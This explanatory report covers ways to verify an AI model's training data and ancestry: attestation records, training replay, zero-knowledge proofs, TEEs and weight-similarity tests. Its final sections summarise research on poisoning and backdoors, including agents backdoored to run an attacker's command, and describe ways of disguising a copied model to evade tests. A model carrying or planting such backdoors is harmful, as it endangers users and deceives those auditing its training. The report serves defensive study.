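The IETF draft *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer a model gives. The trainer hashes every training document, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root, along with the number of documents and a statement about their licences. The record for the weights includes the hash of the data record, which links the model to the dataset.

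With 40,000 photographs, the company would need about 16 hashes to prove that a particular one is in the tree. This would prove that the photograph is on the list, but not that the company trained on it or that unlisted photographs were kept out of training.

An auditor who follows the draft's full procedure verifies every signature and confirms that each record contains the correct hash of the previous one. None of these checks involves the training run. If the company named the factory photographs in its records but trained on the competitor's pictures, the records would still pass the audit. The draft is one person's proposal, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

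A log is harder to falsify if the trainer does not write it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a prototype from Intel Labs that records each stage as it happens:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes every file that enters the training job and checks it against the records of earlier stages.
2. The job runs inside a TEE, the protected part of a processor, while the client records changes to the weights and settings.
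3. When the job ends, the client signs the hashes of the inputs and outputs and a description of the software, using a key that the TEE generated.
4. The signed record includes the hashes of the earlier records, and the client sends it to an extended version of Rekor.

A verifier checks the signatures and compares the recorded software and files with the expected ones, without repeating any training. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The tests used BERT (a small language model from 2018) and search-ranking models built on two language models of about 2 billion parameters.

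Atlas treats model makers, training services and hubs as possible attackers, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and whoever runs the log. Spoczynski and colleagues also name the attestation of graphics processors as a weak point. This is serious for a 3-billion-parameter model because a company would normally train it on those processors. Atlas also cannot record work done outside the system. A trainer could train a model on undisclosed data on another computer and bring it in as the "starting model", and the log would show the file's hash but not how it was trained.

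### Replaying saved checkpoints

Training software routinely saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed using these copies as evidence, under the name proof-of-learning. The trainer keeps the checkpoints, the data used between them and the settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and measures how far the result is from the trainer's copy. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that every step has to meet:

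d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ stands for the weights at checkpoint i, xᵢ for the data used next, g for the training procedure and d for the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is necessary because two computers rarely round their arithmetic exactly the same way.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle who owned a model, and assumed that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training. Other researchers found ways to forge one with less work. A training step changes each weight by the average of the changes that the examples in a batch would make individually. If three photographs would change one weight by 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4. Three other photographs that would change it by 3, 4 and 5 produce the same step, so a trainer could list them instead. An exact match is much harder with billions of weights, but the forger only has to match them to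 within the tolerance, ε.

A company accused of training on a competitor's photographs could try to answer with a forged training log that omits them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would have an absurd result, because two valid records would show that the trainer both did and did not use the same examples.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The verifier should catch a false dataset even if the trainer spends more on the forgery than on the original training run. The paper combines several checks.

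The first fixes the order of the data. The trainer hashes the whole dataset, adds a random number and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one photograph changes the entire order, so a forger cannot pick convenient examples for a particular step.

Another check uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. The verifier tests neighbouring checkpoints on a small sample of the data and looks for that improvement at the point where the model is said to have trained on it. The check exposed records in which the trainer had joined two separate runs or invented the checkpoints in between. It also gave a good estimate of how much of the declared data a trainer had skipped.

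Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test examples it has never seen. In an experiment with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one of the 18 segments of a training run. They added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of program code. The test on recent examples did not detect either addition, but the weights had changed unusually far in that segment, and rerunning it confirmed the discrepancy. A trainer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments can still escape detection, and so might one who removes as much declared data as they add.

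#### How much a random sample catches

Suppose the camera company's run goes once through its 40,000 photographs in 1,000 segments of 40, and the company secretly altered 5 of those segments. A verifier replays 50 segments, chosen at random. The probability that the sample misses all five is

C(995, 50) / C(1000, 50) = (950 × 949 × 948 × 947 × 946) / (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.773

The sample therefore includes an altered segment only 22.7% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the verifier would have to replay 450 segments, almost half the run. If the company had altered 50 segments, the sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time.

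Small changes are the most likely to go undetected, as they are when only sampled blocks of a quantized file are checked. Five segments contain only 200 photographs, but Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents could compromise a language model of any size.

Choi and colleagues estimate that running their new tests on a 1% sample of the data takes 1.3% of the computing used for the original run. Replaying 50 of 1,000 segments adds another 5%. The company would also have to store 1,000 checkpoints, or 6 TB at 6 GB each, plus the extra values the software needs to resume training.

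These results date from 2023, and the largest model tested had 1 billion parameters. The trainer must show the verifier its data, weights and code, and the verifier needs suitable hardware. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist in advance.

### Making the replay exact

A verifier has to accept a tolerance because rounding makes results differ between runs. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the results of two training runs grow increasingly different even when both are carried out honestly.

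In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a way to remove the drift between training runs. The trainer calculates with more digits than the result needs, rounds at agreed points and records how it rounded borderline cases, so that an auditor who repeats the training can round them the same way. Both should then get identical weights, which the auditor can check by comparing hashes.

Exact replay would make checking a segment much more informative, because swapping even one photograph would almost certainly change the hash. It would not change the 22.7% in the example, which depends only on which segments the verifier picks. An auditor who replayed all 1,000 segments could establish that training from the starting weights onward used only the declared data.

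Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that schemes of this kind need an auditor who can repeat the training with comparable computing power. An auditor may be able to afford to repeat a few hours of fine-tuning, but few could afford to retrain a large base model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince a verifier that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. The trainer first commits to its data and weights by publishing short values that fix them without disclosing them. It then expresses the training step as equations, which the verifier checks at random points.

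A small example shows why checking one random point is enough. Suppose a trainer claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 3x + 3, when the last term should be 2. A verifier who tries x = 5 gets 42 on the left and 43 on the right, and rejects the claim. Two different quadratics can agree for at most two values of x. Real systems choose x at random from around 2²⁵⁴ values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

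Training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because every training step also involves calculating how to change the weights. The early systems could therefore handle only small models. Liang and colleagues collected figures on the resources used by three of them, zkPoT, Kaizen and ZKAudit. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes another, zkDL, which took tens of seconds for a network of 10 million parameters.

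*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest models so far. Its system proves steps of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| System | Parameters | Time to commit | Time to prove | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT, 2023 | 1,000 | 3,690 s | 600 s | A whole training run |
| Kaizen, 2024 | 10.1 million | 218 s | 882 s | One training step (proving) |
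| ZKAudit, 2024 | 3.5 million | Included in proving | 328 s | One training step |
| zkLoRA, 2025, smallest model | 3 billion | 156 s | 122 s | One step on one example |
| zkLoRA, 2025, slowest model | 13 billion | 554 s | 249 s | One step on one example |

Verification took less than 4 seconds in every zkLoRA test, but the proving time is an obstacle. At the speed of the 3-billion-parameter model, the camera company would need 56 days on one data-centre graphics processor for the proofs alone, if it proved one pass through 40,000 photographs, one at a time. New commitments for every step would bring the total to 129 days. More processors would shorten the wait. The company would also have to adapt the system to images, because Liao and colleagues trained on text.

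*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving takes only 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. The paper is a weak source, with long passages on unrelated topics such as recognising gestures over Wi-Fi, so its figures are not yet a sound basis for a company's plans.

A proof that links every training step to the next would be the strongest evidence available. It would show that the trainer used the committed data and, because it accounts for every change to the weights, that no other data affected them after training began. It would not show where the data came from. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) raises this objection to earlier systems, which let a trainer prove that it followed the procedure on a dataset that nobody authorised. If the factories signed their photographs, the company could connect those signatures to the commitment.

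The company may also have to disclose its training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data, but that the verifier needs the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, to check the proof.

#### Cheaper proofs of weaker claims

Namazi and colleagues save computation by not proving the training steps. Their method, ZKPROV, links a commitment to the model's weights with a dataset that an authority has signed, and creates a proof in under a second. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the claimed data. That is a large claim for a method that does not examine the training steps, and even if it holds, the model could also have been trained on other data.

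Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score, not what it was trained on, although their title includes the phrase "proof of training". The trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test sequences, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's score on those sequences. A complete proof would take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The researchers calculated these estimates by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial numbers.

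Such a proof would suit a model card. If somebody extended the method to photographs, the company could show an auditor how well its secret 6 GB model performs. The proof would not be evidence about the training data, and Liang and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

### Training inside a TEE

The company could instead train inside a TEE, which can attest to the training software just as a camera attests to the software it runs. The training software adds the hashes of the starting weights, the photographs and the finished model to the signed statement, so a verifier can compare the hashes without seeing the photographs.

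The statement rules out other data only if the training program uses only the files it hashes, and an auditor has to read the program to confirm this. A program that can download more pictures during the run could truthfully list its original inputs and still train on other data.

The slowdown has been the main objection to training in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on several graphics processors. The processors constantly exchange results, and in a TEE they have to encrypt each message and check it on arrival. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four processors took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without TEEs. For GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, it took 41.6 times as long. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced that to 3.03 times.

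Newer results show much lower overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured an overhead of 10% to 13% when training two models, one with 41 billion parameters and one with about 43 billion, on eight NVIDIA B200 processors. At that rate, a 10-hour fine-tuning run would take a little over 11 hours. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but their method is sound because they ran the same jobs on the same machine with the protection on and off.

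Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the TEE was secure. Lee and colleagues also leave out side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing, and Atlas excludes both side channels and physical attacks. These exclusions matter more here than usual. A TEE normally protects a customer from the owner of a rented computer, but a model maker trying to prove its honesty may own the computer and have months of unsupervised access to it. The camera company's evidence would be more convincing if the company trained its model on a cloud provider's machines.

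### The base model the company did not train

The camera company can choose any of these methods for its own fine-tuning, and a TEE looks the most practical. It could give a customer good evidence that the company started with the base model whose hash is 77ae... and fine-tuned it only on the 40,000 photographs. But the base model was trained on far more data, in a laboratory that neither the company nor the customer can inspect.

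Because of this gap, a check that works for models trained from scratch doesn't work for fine-tuned ones. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer that trains on private data first and on approved data afterwards. To detect this, it proposes replaying parts of the run and testing whether the starting weights look random, which already trained weights would not. The camera company's starting weights fail this test because fine-tuning starts from a trained model. The data-based seed has the same limit, because it can fix the order of the photographs but not the starting weights.

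Only the laboratory can make its claim about training data verifiable, either by publishing or escrowing the data and checkpoints or by training in a TEE. The overhead figures above do not apply to large training runs, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine and left out the traffic between machines on which such runs depend. Proving every training step cryptographically is even further off, and Liang and colleagues call it impractical for large language models with current techniques.

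Some makers publish enough for outsiders to try replaying the training. The non-profit EleutherAI released checkpoints for its Pythia models together with the exact order of the training data, so Choi and colleagues could test their methods on these models. A camera company that cares about training data could choose such a base model, though it would have fewer options and might lose some accuracy.

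### Is partial evidence worth having?

The methods leave different things unproved:

| Method | Did the maker use the named data? | Did it use anything else? | Largest model and lowest cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed dataset hash, or a log the maker writes | The maker's word | The maker's word | Little more than the cost of hashing |
| Atlas | Yes, if the hardware and log are sound | Not within the recorded stages | About 2 billion parameters, under 8% (2025) |
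| Sampled replay | Probably, for most of it | Large additions show up, small ones may not | 1 billion parameters, 1.3% plus the replay (2023) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | Not after the starting weights | 13 billion parameters; at best about 2 minutes of proving per example, in zkLoRA (2025) |
| Training in a TEE | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Not after the starting weights, if the program reads only what it hashes | About 43 billion parameters, 10% to 13% (2026) |

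The main argument for partial evidence is that it deters lying. Choi and colleagues assume that a maker will lie only if it expects to get away with it. If a company altered five segments in each of five releases, and each release had a fresh audit, the chance that at least one audit sampled an altered segment would rise from 22.7% for a single release to about 72% for all five. That is a considerable risk for a supplier that depends on repeat orders.

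Evidence can also become more useful later, as a dataset hash does when an auditor asks for the photographs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZKAudit goes further by letting an auditor ask new questions about a provider's data without seeing it, once the provider has committed to the data and proved the training. For example, a competitor that suspects the company used its pictures could ask whether any are in the training set.

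Buyers may read more into such evidence than it supports. A purchasing manager who sees "cryptographically verified training data" on a data sheet will probably assume that somebody has ruled out other data, when the company may only have signed a list. Researchers add to the confusion by using "proof of training" for both a proof of every training step and a proof of a test score. If the claim leads a factory to skip its own tests on cracked parts, it could be worse than no claim at all.

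The danger is real, but it comes more from the label than from the evidence, and the company can reduce it by stating what the evidence does and doesn't cover. The camera's model card might say: "We fine-tuned `open-base-3b` (hash 77ae...) in a TEE on 40,000 photographs (hash c815...), and the signed record is attached. We have not verified what data the base model's maker used."

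## Can the weights themselves show which earlier model they came from?

Suppose the laboratory states in its model card that it trained `open-base-3b` from scratch, but it actually fine-tuned another firm's model and renamed it. The other firm's licence may forbid commercial use, and any backdoor in its model may now be in 10,000 cameras. If that firm later warns its users about a flaw, the camera company will not find the firm's model when it searches its SBOMs.

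The laboratory may be mistaken rather than lying. Cisco, which sells network and security products, says companies often fine-tune downloaded models without keeping a clear record of the changes. Either way, the company can check the weights for traces of the earlier model.

### Why related models have similar weights

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two laboratories that use the same design and data but different random numbers end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually changes them only slightly.

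A common way to compare two lists of weights, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here are the four weights from the quantization example again, with an invented fine-tuned version and an invented unrelated model:

| Version | Weights | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
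| Original | −0.30, −0.07, 0.12, 0.45 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.27, −0.10, 0.15, 0.43 | 0.995 |
| Quantized | −0.30, −0.05, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.999 |
| Separately trained | 0.20, −0.35, 0.41, 0.02 | 0.07 |

Four numbers can easily resemble each other by luck, but millions of them almost never do.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) looks for subtler traces by splitting each table of weights into a set of directions and a strength for each. The strengths help tell model families apart, and the directions help distinguish closely related models.

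### Three tests compared

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, released in April 2026, gives two models a similarity score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a resemblance would be if the models were unrelated. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares only the models' answers. The null hypothesis in the table is the assumption that a statistical test is meant to reject.

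| | Cisco | Zhu and colleagues | Nikolić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | None, only a score with a cut-off | The two models started from independent random weights | The suspect agrees with the supposed parent no more often than with unrelated models |
| Access needed | Both models' files | Both models' weights | Answers from all the models |
| Main test set | 111 pairs | 21 models with the Llama-7B design, making 210 pairs | Over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters |
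| Result | 107 pairs classified correctly | All 69 related pairs found | 90–95% of reported matches correct, 80–90% of derived models found |

### How Cisco's kit works

The kit first compares the two models' configuration files, which give details such as the number and size of the layers. If the designs are identical, or belong to the same family and have matching dimensions, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights.

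This shortcut is risky because, as Cisco says, a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently. The kit did correctly separate Llama 2 from open_llama, an independent reproduction, so this stage evidently does not match every pair of models with very similar designs. But two laboratories that train exactly the same design from scratch could still get a "Confirmed Match". A company should rely instead on the kit's identity score, which is based only on the weights.

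The identity score combines five signals. Two of them use the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word).

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | How similar selected tokens' rows are to each other within each model |
| Embedding Norm Distribution | How the sizes of the rows are distributed, which partly reflects how common each word was in training |
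| Norm Layer Fingerprint | The small layers that rescale values inside the model, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer Energy Profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| WVC | Weights in corresponding layers |

Cisco's announcement describes WVC as a direct comparison of weight values, but the software's instructions describe it as a comparison of statistics for each layer. The score leaves out the tokenizer because unrelated models often share one, as StableLM and Pythia do.

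Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6% at a cut-off of 0.70. These figures imply that the toolkit missed three of the 55 related pairs and wrongly matched one of the 56 unrelated pairs. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary, which could explain the missed pairs but not the false match.

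One false match in 56 is a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, comparing a model with 150 unrelated ones would produce two or three false matches on average. The true rate could be higher, because Cisco chose how much each signal counts using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one it used to measure accuracy. The instructions reasonably call the results strong evidence but "not absolute proof".

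In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (August 2026) applied the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen. They listed each model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models. For Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the neighbours on average, compared with 11.9% for those NVIDIA trained from its own base models and none for those built from Meta's Llama. A separate method that compares how models respond to the same input ranked the three groups in the same order.

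The averages fit the documented history, but neighbour counts cannot show where an individual model came from, because individual models in both the Qwen-based group and NVIDIA's own group had between one and five Qwen neighbours. Chang and colleagues, who work for the companies that make the two tools, also say that similarity alone does not prove descent.

### A test with a known false-alarm rate

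The test by Zhu and colleagues relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of small calculations inside a layer. Shuffling the units and adjusting their connections to match doesn't change the model's answers at all. Ordinary training treats all units alike, so any order is as likely as any other.

The tester matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the matches are in random order. If one descends from the other, each unit usually matches the one in the same position. With four units, unrelated models would match in perfect order by chance one time in 24. With ten units, the chance is one in 3.6 million.

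The test turns this into a p-value, the probability of finding matches at least this orderly if the models are unrelated. A tester who calls two models related only when the p-value is below 0.01 will wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever data their makers used. Cisco's score has no such guaranteed error rate. For related pairs, the p-values were smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁷.

The method also worked after a lot of further training. It still connected Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model that started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

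The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with different random starting weights, and the tests correctly found no relationship between them. A laboratory's model will therefore not look like a copy of a competitor's just because both were trained on the same popular public dataset.

### Testing a model through its answers

A tester often has no access to the weights, because many companies offer their models only as an online service. Nikolić and colleagues send the same random text snippets to a suspected copy and its possible parent, and count how often both models produce the same next token. The researchers repeat the test with unrelated control models, because any two language models will sometimes produce the same token.

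Suppose a suspect model's output matches its possible parent's on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control model's on 430. If the true match rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The method requires the parent to match the suspect more often than every control model does, and it limits the overall risk of a chance result to 5%.

That 5% is not the risk of a false accusation, because two medical models might agree unusually often if their makers used similar texts, and more prompts would only make the resemblance clearer. In the experiments, using more prompts found more derived models but also produced more false matches. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct on the more varied of two test sets. When the tester already suspected a particular parent,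 almost all the reported matches were correct.

*Stemma* (2026) also needs only text from the suspected copy, but the tester must have the original model's scores for every possible next token. That suits a laboratory looking for copies of its own model better than a customer investigating a supplier.

### How Composer 2's base model came to light

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched the model Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's network traffic within hours and found a model name that began with "kimi-k2p5". According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), however, Kimi employees discovered the connection by examining the model.

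A name in network traffic is weak evidence, since anyone can type one. Cursor settled the question by confirming that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also confirmed this and said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial agreement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names the base model and describes the further training.

This did not involve a weight test, and outsiders could not have run one without Composer 2's weights. Even with them, the result would have been uncertain, because Composer 2 had far more retraining than Llemma. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base, so Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much as the base.

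Zhu and colleagues could test Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, because its weights had leaked. They found that it was related to Llama 2-70B.

The origin of Composer 2 still matters to Cursor's customers and to governments. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reported in November 2026 that Cursor had told two US House committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk.

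### What can hide a model's ancestry

Distillation is the hardest case for a weight test. A model trained on another model's answers can start from random weights, so it inherits behaviour but no weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent, but Chang and colleagues use Cisco's definition of provenance, which counts formal distillation as descent. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether the same models are related, so a report should state which definition it uses. A result of "independent" also doesn't rule out inherited flaws, because researchers have shown that specially built backdoors can survive distillation.

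Someone can also disguise a copy deliberately. Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats the basic test by Zhu and colleagues without changing the model's answers. Their second test uses two tables of weights that must be shuffled in the same way for the model to keep working. For each table, it matches one model's units to the other's, then checks whether the two sets of matches agree. This test still detected a relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the basic test, it doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against people who alter a model's answers to avoid detection, and *Stemma* assumes that nobody does.

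Quantization hides much less, because rounding changes each weight only slightly. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), six quantized versions of GPT-2 averaged 0.999 out of 1 for similarity to their originals, while versions with 30% to 70% of their weights removed averaged 0.937. The quantized versions used 8 or 6 bits per weight, slightly more than the cameras' five or so.

A high score cannot replace an exact rebuild, though, because a small malicious edit would barely change it.

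Ancestry also says almost nothing about training data, because `open-base-3b` would still match its fine-tuned version whichever photographs the company had used.

### What the camera company could learn

The company has the base model's files, so it can compare the weights directly. It could start by scanning `open-base-3b` against Cisco's database of about 150 well-known base models. If one of them gets a high identity score, the company can run the test by Zhu and colleagues on that model and `open-base-3b` to get a p-value.

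If it tests all 150 and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, it should accept only p-values below 0.05 ÷ 150, or about 0.0003. The unit-matching test can easily produce values that small for models that really are related. The basic version of the test requires both models to have the same design.

A match would be a good reason to question the laboratory before shipping any cameras, especially if the other model has a restrictive licence. But it would not show who copied whom, because the laboratory might have started from the other model, the other firm might have started from `open-base-3b`, or both might have started from a third model. Release dates and saved checkpoints could help show which of these happened.

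Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and the true parent may be missing from the database or may have passed on its behaviour through distillation. The company should record "no match among about 150 base models" and the date of the scan, rather than "trained from scratch".

An outside auditor could use the same method to test whether the cameras' model is related to `open-base-3b`, as the SBOM states. Unlike an exact rebuild, a weight comparison needs only the 2 GB file and the laboratory's public weights, so the auditor would not need to see the 6 GB model or any of the photographs.

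## Can a correctly signed and documented model still be harmful?

A correctly signed and documented model can still be harmful. An auditor could verify every signature on the cameras' model, match every hash in its SBOM and confirm that it descends from `open-base-3b`, and the cameras could still pass cracked parts whenever a certain sticker is in the picture. The signatures show which company released the files, but not whether it was honest, careful or in control of its own systems.

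| What went wrong | What the signature and records look like | Where an investigator should look |
|---|---|---|
| An honest company trained on data that somebody had tampered with | Valid, and true as far as the company knows | The training data, and tests for hidden behaviour |
| A dishonest maker planted the behaviour | Valid, but the records omit it | Outside tests, and evidence about the training run |
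| An intruder signed with an honest company's key or account | Valid, but the company never approved the release | The signing log, compared with the company's release records |
| An honest model has ordinary faults | Valid and true | Tests on the parts and lighting the cameras will meet |

An ordinary fault in a model can resemble a planted backdoor. If most of the cracked parts in the training photographs lay on blue trays, the model might learn to detect blue trays instead of cracks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which summarises a multi-year programme on backdoors by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such shortcuts "natural trojans". They warn that an attacker who finds one may be able to exploit it like a planted trojan.

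### How little poisoned data is enough

Earlier studies of large language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the biggest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

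The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning, which matters more to the camera company. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

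However, producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more harmful behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the prompts on which at least one attempt contained the command.

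| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request | Rare trigger that an attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived all the clean training, and larger models were more vulnerable. But 0.1% of this training text was about half a million documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, in a single run with the rare trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4%. The 250 documents that sufficed for the gibberish attack are therefore not a threshold for every kind of attack, since ten times as many left only a weak backdoor here.

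Ordinary tests gave no warning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, did find a measurable loss of quality when they corrupted larger shares of the training text. The loss followed an approximate power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. The experiments did not include backdoors, so the result does not contradict the 250-document finding. A company that watches for falling quality may notice bulk contamination and still miss a few hundred targeted documents.

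Attackers also have ways to get such documents into a dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes one, in which outsiders post text on other people's web pages and it survives the dataset's filters. The camera company's photographs come from factories, and none of these experiments used anything like them. But one contractor could supply 250 photographs, 0.6% of the company's 40,000, in an afternoon.

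### Why checking each supplier's data separately can fail

The company might train a small test model on each factory's folder and look for odd behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test could miss a problem, because clean data sometimes strengthens the effect of poisoned data.

In one of their experiments with pictures of handwritten digits, the researchers took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all 7. They also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. A model trained on these pictures mistook a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%.

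In the first training set, every picture of a digit from 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label 7, so the model could learn the label from the digit's shape. With the clean pictures included, shape no longer determined the label, and the patch became the best clue. Clean data had a similar effect on a language model. After fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger, the name Michael.

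The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, as photographs of the same parts from four factories would. The company should therefore also test the model it trains on the combined set.

### What the theory of undetectable backdoors proves

A dishonest maker controls the whole training process, so it can do more than add images to the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such a maker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

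One method of adding a backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects the cameras' files. The maker adds a hidden check that treats tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of a requested loan amount, as a signature on the rest of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the maker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered model differs from the original.

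The other construction defeats even a tester who has the weights and the training data. The maker runs the normal training algorithm on the agreed data but chooses the "random" starting numbers in a special way. A tester could distinguish them from truly random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A proof of correct training therefore can't rule out this attack unless the verifier supplies the random numbers or confirms that the maker drew them fairly.

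These results show only that some backdoors are undetectable. The signature construction isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from a tester who can read the weights, because the tester might notice the extra components. The stronger proof covers only two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and the cameras' model is neither. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

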